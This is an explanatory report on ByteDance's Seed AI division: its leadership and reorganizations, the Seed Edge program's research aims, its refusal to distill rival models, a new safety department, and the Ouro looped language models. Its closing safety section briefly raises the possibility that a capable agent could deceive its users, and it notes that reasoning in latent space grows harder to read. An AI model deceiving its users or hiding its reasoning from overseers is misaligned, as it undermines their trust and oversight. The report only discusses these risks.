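# ByteDance's Seed Edge research program and Top Seed recruitment program

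## ByteDance Seed, its two programs and the people who lead it

ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, researches and trains its foundation models in a division called ByteDance Seed. These large, general-purpose AI models power its products, the best known of which is the chatbot Doubao. Seed Edge, which ByteDance announced on 23 January 2025, is the part of the division reserved for long-term, uncertain research on artificial general intelligence. Top Seed is a recruitment program, started in 2024, that brings new PhD graduates and student researchers into Seed. Its recruits do not necessarily work in Seed Edge. Qin Yujia, for example, joined through Top Seed and now runs a department that prepares models for office products.

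Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. Pre-training is the first stage of making a model, in which it learns from very large amounts of data. Post-training is further training that shapes the model's behavior and skills. Objectives and key results (OKRs) are periodic targets that many technology companies use to direct and assess their staff.

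### From AI Lab to Seed

ByteDance set up its first AI research department, AI Lab, in 2016. Much of the lab's work supported the company's successful products of the time, which were built on recommendation algorithms, such as the news app Toutiao and the video app Douyin. *29岁曾妍背后，字节正在组建一支怎样的AI军团？*, a December 2026 overview by the technology site Leiphone (雷峰网), cites the business outlet LatePost as reporting that before 2023 about 100 people in AI Lab worked on natural language processing, only about ten of them on large language models. The rest worked on translation and product improvement.

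After ChatGPT came out, ByteDance founded Seed in early 2023 and put Zhu Wenjia in charge. Zhu had joined the company in 2015, run Toutiao and headed research and development for TikTok worldwide. A sister team, Flow, builds the apps, including Doubao. In early 2024 both teams became top-level departments, on a par with Douyin and reporting to chief executive Liang Rubo, according to *顾全全离开字节Seed，豆包收费是一条暗线* (2026), a profile by the business commentary outlet Zimubang (字母榜). Top Seed started in 2024 and Seed Edge in January 2025. During 2025 ByteDance merged what remained of AI Lab (AI for science, robotics and responsible AI) into Seed.

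Leiphone, citing its own information, reports that the division has about 1,000 people. DoNews' running list of news about the division, *字节Seed*, includes a June 2025 headline about an expansion of perhaps more than 300 people. It is unclear whether 300 is the increase or the total, so the figure is hard to compare with Leiphone's.

### The chain of command

Almost everything publicly known about who answers to whom at Seed comes from unnamed insiders, much of it through LatePost, whose reports other outlets repeat. For example, Bloomberg's *ByteDance Hires Top AI Researcher From DeepSeek* (Wang, 2026) reported that the researcher Guo Daya had joined ByteDance, relying entirely on a LatePost report that cited unnamed sources. Several articles making the same claim may therefore all rely on a single source.

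Reporting of this kind is fairly reliable on facts that many employees can look up, such as a department's name, who heads it and who that person reports to. It is much less reliable on motives, because an insider sees only part of a large division, often has a stake in the story, and can rarely know why the chief executive moved a team or why a colleague resigned.

Wu Yonghui's move from Google to ByteDance in February 2025 is relatively well attested, because several outlets had their own sources. The Information cited two ByteDance employees, and the South China Morning Post's *ByteDance restructures AI division, hiring new expert from Google amid DeepSeek pressure* cited staff with access to the internal reporting system. Lv's *China's TikTok Owner Taps Google AI Expert Wu Yonghui* relayed rumors, unconfirmed by the company, that he started on February 17. If that date is right, he joined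 three and a half weeks after ByteDance announced Seed Edge, so he took over the program rather than launching it.

Wu had joined Google in 2008 and spent nearly 17 years there. He worked first on search ranking and later in the Google Brain group, where he led the neural machine translation system GNMT (Tech Buzz China, 2026). In 2023 he became a vice president of research at Google DeepMind and one of the main researchers on its Gemini models.

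At Seed, Wu became head of foundational research, a post that TechNode, citing the Chinese outlet Jiemian, likened to chief scientist. He reported directly to Liang, as TikTok's chief executive does. Zhu continued to run the applied side and also reported to Liang, but several of his senior people moved to Wu's team: Li Hang, who directed AI Lab; Xiang Liang, who had led the development of the Doubao language model; and Huang Wenhao, a co-founder of the start-up 01.AI. Liang had also told staff his goals for 2025, one of which, according to Pandaily's *ByteDance Adjusts AI Department “Seed”, Yonghui Wu Becomes New Head*, was to put pushing the limits of "intelligence" ahead of product figures such as Doubao's daily users.

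Pandaily's headline was slightly premature. Seed had two leaders of equal rank for about eight months, until Zhu began reporting to Wu in October 2025. That put Wu in charge of both research and application.

Zhang Yiming, ByteDance's founder, is no longer chief executive but has been personally involved, meeting experts and urging work on foundational questions, TechNode reported when Seed Edge began. The investor Xu Xin said on a podcast that Zhang gives half his time to Seed. She was using him as an example in advice to another founder, so the figure is better taken as an impression. *张一鸣为什么把50%的时间给了Seed？*, an August 2026 column on the technology site TMTPost (钛媒体), starts from her figure.

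No reliable source names the head of Seed Edge. TechNode's account of the launch mentions five research areas and Zhang's interest, but no leader. According to a summary of the August 2026 reorganization on the brokerage site Webull, Seed has appointed separate leaders for AI security and for other frontier exploration, but the summary does not name them either. Wu heads all of Seed's research, so Seed Edge presumably answers to him ultimately, but it is not known who decides what it works on from day to day.

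### Edge, Focus and Base

Wu began by meeting more than 100 core researchers one by one, according to LatePost's account as retold by Leiphone, and concluded that Seed had plenty of talent but that its groups worked together badly. ByteDance's practice of letting different teams try rival technical approaches at the same time, then deciding which to fund, helps explain this. In video generation, for example, AI Lab had a project called PixelDance, while a second team under Jiang Lu, hired from Google, built a model called Seaweed by a different method.

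That approach is sensible while nobody knows which route is right. It works less well for training one very large language model, because different groups supply the data, algorithms and computing infrastructure, and a fault in any of these three can delay the whole run.

In 2025 Seed divided its research into three layers by how far off the results are. Edge does long-term exploration, Focus develops the next generation of models, and Base trains and delivers the current one. The Edge layer shares its name and purpose with Seed Edge, so Wu probably gave an existing program a fixed place in the structure. Such a split can protect slow research from release deadlines, but it can also isolate that research from the people who train the big models. That may be why Wu also pressed groups to share data and code, and why teams that had met once every three months began to report every month, with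 some core teams reporting every two weeks.

In the second half of 2025, according to LatePost, the training of Seed's next Doubao model became unstable as the model grew, until the run could hardly continue. Several teams spent about three months changing the architecture and training data before Doubao 2.0 came out, just ahead of the Spring Festival in February 2026.

Gu Quanquan, a machine-learning professor at UCLA who worked at Seed from 2023 until June 2026, made a related complaint in an interview on LatePost's podcast. He said that colleagues had proposed certain technical solutions months earlier, and that the team discussed and tested them at length, then chose the original proposal anyway. He is the only named critic, which gives his account some extra weight, but it is less independent of the other criticism than it appears because it came through the same outlet. Months of testing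 before a very large training run are also not obviously wasted, since the team could only know afterwards that the first idea was right.

Zimubang had described Gu as Seed's head of pre-training, which a person at Seed denied to Jiemian. 界面新闻's *独家｜字节Seed相关人士回应顾全全离职传闻* (2026) quotes this person as saying that Gu took part in some of the work on pre-training and on predicting the structure of biological molecules, but headed neither the pre-training nor the drug-discovery effort. The denial is relevant to how much he could see, but it doesn't address the charge of slowness, to which no public reply from Seed has appeared.

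Seed made a bold choice in at least one reported case. In late 2025 Zeng Yan, a young researcher on video generation, wanted to train a model with at least 200 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns). Colleagues thought 100 billion would be safer and cheaper. According to the news site 36Kr, Wu and Zhou Chang, who then led visual generation, backed her at a formal review, and Seedance 2.0, released in February 2026, drew wide attention. One success in video is weak evidence of how the language teams make decisions, but it is evidence against general paralysis at Seed.

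### The reorganization of August 2026

The second round of changes went further than the first because it reorganized the departments themselves. TechNode's *ByteDance reorganizes Seed foundation-model team amid reported 5 trillion-parameter model plans* (2026) lists four new first-level departments, and 钛媒体's *字节Seed大重组*, an October 2026 commentary also published on TMTPost, names their heads. All four report to Wu.

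| Department | Head | Task | Where its people came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrain Data | Li Chenggang | Supplies pre-training data for all kinds of model | Separate data teams for text, code, vision and speech |
| Horizon RL | Tang Shengyu | Raises the models' basic ability through reinforcement learning, that is, training by trial and reward | Post-training, reasoning and visual understanding |
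| Product Posttrain-Work | Qin Yujia | Post-trains models that carry out office and business tasks | The earlier post-training effort |
| Product Posttrain-Chat | Zhu Wenjia | Post-trains conversation models for consumer products | The former Application team, renamed |

The reasoning matches what Wu's interviews suggested. One group now prepares data for all the kinds of model, whereas four groups had each prepared it for their own kind. "Horizon" is an older label at Seed. The division's research page, *LLM*, uses it for work on the limits of long reasoning, which aims to solve problems that people cannot yet solve. So Seed's work outside the Edge layer includes ambitious research as well as product work.

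Seed then added a department for safety and alignment in October and a unit called Seed Model-MaaS Infra in November. DoNews' *字节组织架构新调整* reports, citing an internal notice, that the November unit took in the developers of Ark, the platform ByteDance's cloud business uses to serve models to customers. They now report to Xiang Liang, while sales stayed with the cloud business. Seed is therefore now responsible for running models as a service as well as for inventing and training them.

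TMTPost's columnist sees all this as turning a research institute into a weapons factory. That description fits the four departments in the table fairly well, since they all either provide inputs to large models or finish them. It fits less well with the separate leaders for frontier exploration that Webull mentions, which suggest that Seed kept its exploratory work separate from model production.

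Zhu has since appeared publicly as a leader of post-training, much as the leaks described, in a speech at a scholarship ceremony. 王 (2026) printed the text on 5 December in *事关AI大模型，字节罕见发声！*. Zhu also conceded that ByteDance is not at the front of the current wave and that its gap to the frontier labs, the companies with the strongest models, is still fairly large, so the evidence for the pressure behind the reorganizations, at least, comes not only from anonymous sources.

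### Who left in 2026

Seed had already lost seven senior researchers in 2025, some of them to Meta and Apple, according to an item in DoNews' list. By April 2026, more than 70 staff in total had left within a year, about 30 of them for AI infrastructure jobs at Tencent. That is about 7 percent of the division, if it already had 1,000 people. Later departures were fewer and more senior.

Gu left in June. Fu Yue, who had built ByteDance's Global Data team and supplied Seed with training data, withdrew in August, when ByteDance made AI data and security a top-level department under Wang Yinglei, a manager from TikTok. Huang Wenhao left in October. He had overseen the training of the Yi-34B model at 01.AI, joined Seed in August 2024 to plan technical projects, and moved to model evaluation once he reported to Wu. *字节Seed模型评测负责人黄文灏离职，或转身创业* (2026), from the news portal Phoenix (凤凰网), reports that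 he left as Seed was spreading evaluation across several engineering groups.

字母榜's *张楠退场，字节“换血”抗焦虑* (2026) offers one explanation for most of these exits, which is that people who lost their own departments in a merger saw no reason to stay. The dates fit this explanation well for Fu Yue and loosely for Huang. But the article also mentions valuations of $200 million to $1.5 billion for companies founded by former ByteDance staff, and an offer on that scale could tempt someone whose department was still intact.

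Zhou Chang came in 2024 from Alibaba, where he was a technical leader on its Qwen models. AASTOCKS's *ByteDance Reportedly Restructures Seed Architecture, Further Centralizes Mgmt of Robotics R&D Resources* relays a LatePost report that he gained responsibility for robotics in June 2026, in addition to multimodal research, the work on images, video and sound. Two months later, the reorganization moved part of his research, on models that handle images and language together, into the main language-model effort.

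On 26 October, rumors spread that he had handed in his resignation to start a robotics company. 界面新闻's *Seedance核心研发负责人周畅离职创业？* (2026) quotes a person close to ByteDance as saying that Zhou "has not left". Taken literally, this doesn't rule out a resignation, since he could have been working out a notice period. Five days later, the outlet Z Finance reported that he had left to found a physical AI company (AI that acts in the real world, for instance through robots) with money from a leading dollar fund. 凤凰网's *消息称字节Seed核心负责人周畅离职创业，方向物理AI* (2026), which carried the report, noted that ByteDance had made no further comment.

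The accounts also differ on his successor. Z Finance thought a TikTok employee might take over his work. Zimubang wrote in December that Zeng Yan had done so, and she had been taking on parts of it since the summer. Zimubang attributes his departure to the August merger, but Leiphone, writing a day earlier, found the public reports too inconsistent to establish a direct link between the merger and his departure.

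## What ByteDance says about Seed Edge and its AGI aims

ByteDance has described Seed Edge mainly in three texts: the January 2025 announcement, the program's current web page and a December 2026 speech by Zhu Wenjia. These are good evidence of the company's intentions and rules, but much weaker evidence that managers follow the rules under pressure, since the company wrote the texts partly to attract researchers.

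### The five research directions

ByteDance Seed (2025) named five preliminary directions in *Embarking on the Unknown Frontiers of AI* and promised dedicated computing resources for every topic it selected.

The first topic was reasoning. OpenAI's o1 model had shown in late 2024 that a model solves harder problems if it works through them at length before answering. ByteDance thought research on this was still at an early stage and suggested three ways forward. Developers could use as much computing power for reinforcement learning as for pre-training, a very large increase at the time. They could alternate the two stages repeatedly. Or they could find a form of test-time scaling (giving a model more computation while it answers) that works on all kinds of problems. The third is hard because reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming,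 and a computer can't do that for most questions.

The perception direction is meant to address the limits of language, since a model that learns mostly from text learns mostly what people have written down. ByteDance wants to compress raw real-world data into "world models", which represent how things look and behave and can predict what happens next. It also wants a model to use the same internal representation to understand images and to generate them, whereas many systems use separate ones.

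In its hardware direction, Seed Edge aims to design models around the next generation of hardware, for both training and everyday use, because the best design may change as chips change. Nearly all large language models now use a design called the transformer. ByteDance attributes the transformer's efficiency mainly to how well it suits graphics processors (GPUs), which do many calculations at once. In training, a transformer can process all the words of a passage in parallel, while older recurrent networks had to process them one at a time.

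The direction on new learning paradigms is the most radical. Today's models learn by predicting the next token, or fragment, of a text. After each batch of predictions, back-propagation calculates how much each parameter contributed to the error, and the training program adjusts the parameters to reduce it. ByteDance asked for more efficient alternatives to next-token prediction, to back-propagation, and to the overall recipe of large-scale pre-training followed by alignment. It proposed to start by studying how models acquire their abilities and comparing this with how living things learn. Researchers have proposed replacements for back-propagation for decades without displacing it, so this direction is also the most likely to fail.

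The fifth direction is to find the next thing to scale, after pre-training and test-time computation. The announcement contains no candidate.

The program's current page, ByteDance Seed's *Seed Edge*, lists four research areas. Reasoning, perception and hardware remain, and the new area is agents, meaning models that act on what they see and hear and use tools as they go. Reasoning now covers memory, learning while in use, and "intrinsic rewards", which come from the model itself rather than an outside grader. Hardware now includes models with long-term memory that can interact in real time.

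The page no longer lists new learning paradigms and the next scaling direction as separate areas. Some of their content remains, since learning while in use is different from learning in one big training run, and the page presents the EdgeBench project as having found a new scaling law. The page no longer mentions the search for alternatives to back-propagation and next-token prediction, which ByteDance may have dropped or may have left out to shorten the list. The research it now advertises is closer to what other large labs work on than the 2025 list was.

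### Working rules and the STEM Fellows Program

The page also says that Seed Edge has no OKRs or half-yearly reviews, and that ByteDance allots computing resources to each project for its team to manage. It describes the research groups as small and flat, so that anyone can easily propose a topic, and says the company encourages the groups to work with other teams.

Zhu put the exemption more strongly, saying that Seed had abolished both OKRs and performance assessment for the department to fully protect long-term exploration. On the page, however, ByteDance promises "extended evaluation cycles", which suggests that researchers are still assessed, but less often. Neither text specifies the frequency or standard of assessment, or its effect on pay.

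雷峰网's *Seed STEM科学家计划启动* (2026) reports that the Edge team launched the Seed STEM Fellows Program on 23 July 2026 to work with 100 researchers from other fields on real scientific problems, offering them ample computing power and highly competitive pay. According to ByteDance Seed, applicants need a PhD in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, current enrollment in such a PhD program, or equivalent research experience. They must also program well and already use AI heavily in their work. Established scholars and senior industry experts join as scientific advisors, and doctoral students join as interns.

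The first group works on site for about six months, for now in Beijing's Haidian district. That is short for the kind of research Seed Edge advertises, but long enough for specialists to find out where the models fail on real problems in their field, which is probably much of what Seed gains from the arrangement. Applicants had until 30 September to describe one or two key challenges in their discipline. In December Zhu said the collaborations had made some progress, but did not say how many of the 100 places Seed had filled.

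In a speech, Zhang Yiming urged Seed to think long-term. Gong (2026), in *有多少打工人，倒在了老板的长期主义*, a column on the business site Huxiu, doubts that employees can be so patient. Gong argues that the long term means the company's survival to an owner but keeping a career to an employee. Companies preach the owner's version, Gong writes, while judging staff by monthly reports, quarterly reviews and rankings that push out the lowest-rated. Someone who takes on a question that needs several years may therefore be gone before it is answered. Gong adds that AI trends change about every six months, so a whole team can be merged into another before its work is finished.

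Seed Edge's exemption deals with the first of these problems, provided managers honor it. It doesn't address reorganizations, and Seed had a large one in the same month as Gong's column. It also covers only one department. A promising idea from Seed Edge has to go through the teams that train the big models before it can affect a product, and those teams still have release dates and, presumably, OKRs. Gong mentions that in June 2026 ByteDance told staff it would judge managers across the company, in promotions and yearly assessments, on whether they give people context and let them decide. That might help, but it changes how managers behave more than how long an employee can go without results.

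### Zhu Wenjia's case for AGI

Zhu's speech at the scholarship ceremony on 3 December 2026 was the first time a manager had systematically explained Seed's technical thinking in public, according to 凤凰网. 凤凰网科技 published the full text the next day in *字节Seed首次系统披露AGI路线* (2026).

Zhu expects the benefits of AGI to be mostly scientific. It could help cure diseases, discover materials, reveal new physical laws and explore the universe. Zhu thinks this wave of AI will be more disruptive than the personal computer or the web, and perhaps as important as the scientific revolution of the 16th and 17th centuries. As evidence, Zhu cites recent progress in mathematics, saying that models went from gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad to solving the Navier–Stokes problem and the Riemann hypothesis in little more than a year.

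ByteDance Seed also states this ambition outside Seed Edge. Its language-model team's page lists the goal of building a "Super Intelligence System" to speed up science, the economy and daily life.

Zhu gave several reasons why ByteDance trails the frontier labs. OpenAI and Anthropic started earlier, know more about research and engineering, and have invested heavily. They had bet on test-time computation by the second half of 2024, and AI then improved at coding faster than ByteDance had imagined. They also have more data. Zhu cited an industry guess that the frontier labs pre-train on nearly 200 trillion tokens (fragments of text), at least half of them synthetic, or written by AI models. Producing 100 trillion good synthetic tokens may require generating 1,000 trillion, because developers have to discard most of the output. On those figures, producing the data takes an enormous amount of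 computing power before training begins.

ByteDance is concentrating on scale. Zhu invoked the "bitter lesson", the computer scientist Richard Sutton's argument that general methods that use more computation eventually outperform methods that build in human expertise. Zhu said small models may do well on everyday tasks but can improve only so far on unusual ones. A larger model can also learn from valuable signals that appear only rarely in its training data. ByteDance has therefore not invested in any outside company that makes general-purpose models, and Seed's next-generation base model will be significantly larger.

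*字节讨论训超5万亿参数模型*, a LatePost exclusive by 陈 and 高 (2026), reported that ByteDance was discussing a model with more than 5 trillion parameters, compared with 2.8 trillion for Moonshot's Kimi K3. Xiang Liang was to lead the work. One person close to Seed called it "like a gamble". OODA Loop's *ByteDance targets mega AI model nearing Anthropic's Mythos* relayed a report, based on three people familiar with the matter, that ByteDance had begun early training of a model with as many as 10 trillion parameters. The two accounts are compatible, and both describe a project that may never lead to a release.

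A bigger model needs more computing power, and Zhu said resources were not plentiful, so Seed also tries to get more out of each chip. Its MegaScale training system, built in 2023, used over 55% of the chips' theoretical capacity, which Zhu said was more than 1.3 times the figure for the leading open-source framework at the time. Seed also pre-trained its open Seed-OSS models on Chinese chips in 2025 to prepare for larger runs on the next generation. Although Zhu described resources as limited, 凤凰网 also cites a Bloomberg report from May that ByteDance's management was considering capital spending of $70 billion in 2026 and $100 billion in 2027.

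### The decision not to distill

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Copying the stronger model's worked-out reasoning saves a developer a lot of time and computing power. Zhu called distillation the easiest way to release a strong model within a few months, and gave two reasons for refusing to use it.

Zhu expects that copying models' written reasoning will stop working. Models will do more of their thinking in latent space, in internal numbers that they never write out, and the reasoning they still write out will become odder and harder to read, so there will be less worth copying. Some of Seed Edge's own experiments, on a model called Ouro, aim to move more reasoning into latent space.

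Zhu gave more weight to the other reason, which is that distillation obscures feedback on a team's own methods. Adding a few trillion tokens of good distilled data in post-training improves a model quickly, whether or not its pre-training was good. The team then can't tell which of its own methods worked, and it never builds the experience it needs to invent something new.

This argument is serious, but it proves less than Zhu wants. A team can test a model before post-training starts, and Zhu cited one such measure elsewhere in the speech when describing how fast the pre-training loss (the model's error in predicting text) of Seed's internal models had fallen this year. Distilled data added later cannot affect that number. But a low loss doesn't guarantee a useful model, and a team that ships good products using distilled data may lose the motivation to find flaws in the underlying model,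 though a disciplined team could reduce that risk.

Zhang had settled the matter inside the company in July 2026, at a meeting of all Seed staff. According to DoNews, which relayed a report by The Information based on two employees, Zhang rarely speaks at such meetings and did so after other managers had explained the policy. Zhang said ByteDance "should be willing to sacrifice some short-term gains" for longer-term goals, without specifying them. In the fullest account, by 陈 and 高, Zhang argued that distillation copies what Anthropic's Claude can already do, so a company that relies on it can approach Claude but is unlikely to overtake it. Zhang also told staff not to be too anxious, accepted that Seed's models would trail for a while, and called coding a key direction but only one of today's hot topics. Zhang praised the video model Seedance as the kind of distinctive work Seed should do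 more of.

Zhang's remarks are second-hand, but the policy is well documented. The Beijing News had its own sources inside ByteDance, and both Zhu and chief executive Liang Rubo have since defended the policy. Lv (2026) reports in *张一鸣定调坚持自研后，字节开了一场全员会* that Liang told the whole company on 6 August to accept being behind in the short term, and that he denied outside pressure had forced the decision.

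The policy's scope is less clear. TechNode's *Zhang Yiming Says ByteDance's Seed Team Won't Rely on AI Distillation* (2026) notes that nobody had reported a companywide ban on every form of distillation. Zhang objected to using other companies' outputs, so Seed can still train on text from its own models, which a developer that wants trillions of synthetic tokens can hardly avoid. Lv reports that Seed looks for unusual use of outside models and filters open-source model data more strictly, to stop researchers from quietly training on the results. Those checks would mean the rule is enforced, but the only evidence for them comes from inside ByteDance. The Next Web reported in September 2026 that US security agencies had accused six Chinese AI companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale, so a Chinese developer's claims about distillation now carry less weight abroad, whether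 or not it is one of the six.

The Information reports that employees have long argued about distillation, and that the argument intensifies whenever a Chinese rival releases a strong open model. Some see the refusal to distill as one reason Seed's language models have fallen behind their Chinese competitors. Their view has some support, since Seed 2.0 had a muted reception in February 2026 while models from Zhipu and Moonshot were winning over programmers.

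### When ByteDance expects to catch up

In November 2026 several outlets reported that Zhang had told the AI teams that ByteDance could compete with OpenAI and Anthropic but would catch up with the best technology in "2029 or 2030 at the earliest". The estimate appears to come from Bloomberg, which cited people familiar with the meeting. *张一鸣：字节有能力与 Anthropic 和 OpenAI 竞争* (杨, 2026) summarized Bloomberg's report around midday on 12 November. Less than three hours later, Yicai carried a version from the news site The Paper, which said it had several sources of its own. 字母榜 repeated the dates in December without adding new evidence.

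Two outlets say that they confirmed the remark separately, though their sources may well have sat in the same meeting. The versions differ only on how much less pre-training data Seed had than its leading rivals. In 杨's summary, Zhang said that it had several orders of magnitude less, while The Paper wrote only that it had less. The milder wording is more plausible, because two orders of magnitude below 200 trillion tokens would be 2 trillion, less than the "few trillion" that Zhu mentioned as a possible addition in post-training alone. Zhu said that the frontier labs have several times as much data as Chinese companies.

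"At the earliest" also makes the estimate a lower limit, not a target date. Zhu gave no date in December but hoped Seed would catch up in pre-training as soon as possible. Zhu admitted that ByteDance was not fully confident of ever reaching the top, and said that if it failed, its insistence on doing its own research could hurt it badly.

### Safety and the Model-Alignment & Preparedness department

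The only risks Zhu discussed in the speech were risks to ByteDance. Zhu did not discuss the possibility that people could misuse very capable AI or lose control of it.

The safety and alignment department that Seed had recently added works on this. TechNode's *ByteDance's Seed AI lab creates dedicated model safety and alignment department* (2026) summarizes an internal email, first reported by The Paper on 13 October, that calls the department Model-Alignment & Preparedness. Yan Lin leads it and reports to Wu Yonghui. Its staff come from the existing Responsible AI team and partly from the Chat team.

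Alignment here means making models behave as people intend and within safety limits, and preparedness means preparing for the dangers of more capable models. The department writes specifications for how models should behave, trains them to comply, tests their safety, builds protective systems and watches for problems after release. The email highlights agents and the danger that an advanced model could help somebody make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Seed also plans to cooperate publicly with outside researchers and independent testers. Yicai Global's *ByteDance's Seed to Form New Unit to Tackle Advanced AI Risks* repeats The Paper's description of Seed as the first frontier lab in China with such a department.

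Seed also has a commercial motive. DoNews reports that Seed internally believes safety will determine whether companies can use its models on a large scale. This is reasonable, because customers have much more to lose from a mistake when an agent opens files and operates company systems than when it writes a paragraph of text. Chinese regulators issued guidelines in May 2026 that require agents to stay within the permissions that users give them. In *字节Seed单设安全部门*, an analysis for the financial news site Wallstreetcn, Zheng (2026) sees an overlap between these guidelines and the department's tasks but doubts that regulation alone explains the change.

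Zheng mainly asks whether the department has any power over releases. ByteDance had not disclosed whether the department takes part in release reviews, or can demand more tests or hold back a feature. Zheng contrasts this with Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties stronger safeguards to set levels of capability, and argues that Seed should now publish similar mechanisms rather than more principles: which models it tests, how outside testers are involved, and what happens when a test reveals something dangerous. In December, Zhu spent part of the speech on how Seed organizes itself for AGI, including Seed Edge's exemption and a scheme that rewards staff for pointing out problems, but did not mention the new department.

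## What Seed Edge's published experiments found

On Seed Edge's page, ByteDance Seed presents two research achievements: Ouro, a family of small language models from October 2025, and EdgeBench, a test for AI agents from July 2026. One of the program's original goals was to find the next thing to scale, and each project proposes a candidate. Ouro proposes the number of times a model reuses its own layers, and EdgeBench proposes the time an agent spends working on a task and learning from the results.

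Both papers credit ByteDance Seed rather than Seed Edge specifically, so that page is the evidence linking them to Seed Edge. About half of Ouro's 33 authors list Seed as an affiliation, and the others come from places such as Princeton, UC Santa Cruz and Mila, the Quebec AI institute. Mila's Yoshua Bengio was one of Ouro's supervisors. Rui-Jie Zhu, who proposed the project, was affiliated with both Seed and UC Santa Cruz. An outside partner, UniPat, worked on 13 of EdgeBench's software tasks. Huang Wenhao, who has since left ByteDance, supervised Ouro and advised EdgeBench.

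### How Ouro reuses its layers

A transformer represents each token as a list of numbers, its hidden state. In an ordinary transformer, the state passes once through a stack of layers, and each layer adjusts it using the model's parameters and the states of earlier tokens. After the last layer, an output step converts the state into probabilities for the next token.

*Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a looped transformer, which passes each hidden state through the same layers several times. The smaller Ouro model has 1.4 billion parameters and 24 layers. When a state leaves layer 24, the model feeds it back into layer 1. The second pass gives a different result because its input is different. After four passes the state has gone through 96 layer steps, but the model stores parameters for only 24 layers. The larger model has 2.6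 billion parameters and 48 layers, so four passes take 192 steps. Researchers call this latent reasoning because the intermediate results stay in the hidden state and never become text.

Easy tokens don't need four passes, so a small component called the exit gate decides when to stop. After each pass it calculates the probability λ of stopping now, given that the model has not stopped already. The probability of having stopped by pass n is then

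1 − (1 − λ₁)(1 − λ₂)…(1 − λₙ).

The model stops at the first pass where this total reaches a threshold the user sets. Suppose the gate gives 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7 for the first three passes. The totals are then 0.10, 0.46 and 0.84, so the model stops after the third pass with a threshold of 0.8 and after the second with a threshold of 0.4. If it reaches the fourth pass, it stops there whatever the total.

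Later passes usually predict better, so training gives them more weight, which improves them further. Without a correction, the gate would learn to always use the last pass. Zhu and colleagues added a reward for spreading the probability over different stopping points. In a second stage, they froze the language model and trained only the gate, teaching it to continue when another pass would noticeably reduce the prediction error. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, the model scored about 66% with an average of 2.5 passes, compared with about 67% when it always used four. A much simpler rule, which stops once the hidden state barely changes between passes, came within one or two points of the trained gate.

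### Training and scores

The team pre-trained Ouro on 7.7 trillion tokens, all from public datasets. They started with eight passes, but training became unstable, so they cut the number to four. To make the larger model, they duplicated the layers of the partly trained smaller one. They then fine-tuned both on about 8.3 million examples, mostly mathematics and code, to produce "Thinking" versions.

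The team also tried reinforcement learning, but it did not improve the models. The software that generates text quickly during such training requires a fixed number of layer steps, which conflicts with the exit gate. Fixing the number at four removed the conflict, but the models still did not improve. The team suspects that models this small had little left to gain after so much fine-tuning.

The main comparison was with other companies' open models, including Alibaba's Qwen3. These are the scores before fine-tuning, in percent:

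| Test | Ouro 1.4B | Qwen3 4B | Ouro 2.6B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 67.35 | 73.19 | 74.60 | 76.63 |
| BBH (varied reasoning problems) | 71.02 | 70.95 | 80.46 | 77.65 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 78.92 | 72.86 | 81.58 | 83.09 |
| MATH500 (harder mathematics) | 82.40 | 59.60 | 90.85 | 62.30 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 74.40 | 77.40 | 78.70 | 84.80 |

Ouro performs about as well as models two to three times its size, especially on reasoning, but it does not beat them on every test. The fine-tuned 2.6B Thinking model also had mixed results. It narrowly beat Qwen3 8B on OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad problems (76.4 against 75.3), but trailed it on the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition (50.3 against 66.7).

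These comparisons mix the effects of looping and training data. Ouro's last pre-training stage included many questions with worked answers, which probably accounts for some of its very large lead on MATH500. An experiment in the appendix separates the two effects better. Zhu and colleagues trained looped and ordinary models of five sizes, from 53 million to 1.36 billion parameters, on the same 20 billion tokens. The ordinary models applied as many layers as the looped models did in all their passes, but each layer had its own parameters. The ordinary models had higher average scores in every comparison. With four passes, the gap ranged from 3.9 percentage points for the smallest models in the comparison to 2.5 for the largest. Looping therefore gives part of the benefit of a deeper model without the memory needed to store one.

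Ouro doesn't save much computation per token, though. Four passes take roughly four times as much work as one, so Ouro 1.4B does about as much per token as an ordinary model with five or six billion parameters, and more than Qwen3 4B. Training Ouro probably took less computation in total than training Qwen3, even with the repeated passes, because Qwen3 was trained on 36 trillion tokens.

Each pass also keeps its own record of earlier tokens, which would quadruple the memory needed for these records. The team found that keeping only the last pass's record while the model writes an answer barely changed its GSM8K score and lowered its MATH500 score by two points.

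### Why repetition helps

A looped model could do better because it stores more facts or because it uses its stored facts more effectively. To test the first possibility, the team trained very small models on biographies of up to 500,000 invented people. Looped and ordinary models both stored about two bits of information per parameter, so looping did not increase how much they could store.

For the second, they used nested arithmetic problems that a model had to answer without writing out any steps. On problems with 24 operations, a three-layer model that looped four times got 92.2% right. The same model without looping got 11.0%, and an ordinary 12-layer model, which does the same amount of computation, got 34.8%. The looped model's lead over the 12-layer model was much smaller on easier problems, with 97.9% against 93.6% for 10 operations and 95.8% against 94.4% for 16.

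The MMLU results fit this explanation. When the number of passes increased from one to four, Ouro 1.4B's accuracy rose from 31% to 79% on elementary mathematics but only from 36% to 39% on global facts.

Zhu and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason. They treat facts as points joined by links, and the task is to determine whether a route exists between two points. Each pass can join two known routes into one twice as long, so the number of passes needed grows only with the logarithm of the distance. They proved this for a simplified looped transformer whose attention and normalization differ from Ouro's, so the proof doesn't establish that Ouro itself works this way.

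The evidence supports increasing loop depth from one pass to about four in small models. The paper describes loop depth as a third scaling axis, beside model size and data, but this is premature until researchers show that the gains continue beyond about four passes. Training with eight passes was unstable, and a model trained with four gets worse when it runs for more. The 2.6B Thinking model's OlympiadBench score fell from 76.4 at four passes to 39.3 at eight.

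### Safety tests and oversight

The team tested safety with 330 harmful requests in 11 categories and had OpenAI's GPT-4o grade the answers. GPT-4o gave the worst grade to 0.9% of the answers from Ouro 1.4B Thinking (about three answers) and 0.3% of those from the 2.6B version (about one). Qwen3-4B-Thinking also had 0.9%. Ouro's answers became safer with more passes, even past the fourth, where general ability declined. These results are encouraging, but a test of responses to harmful requests can't show whether a capable agent would deceive its users.

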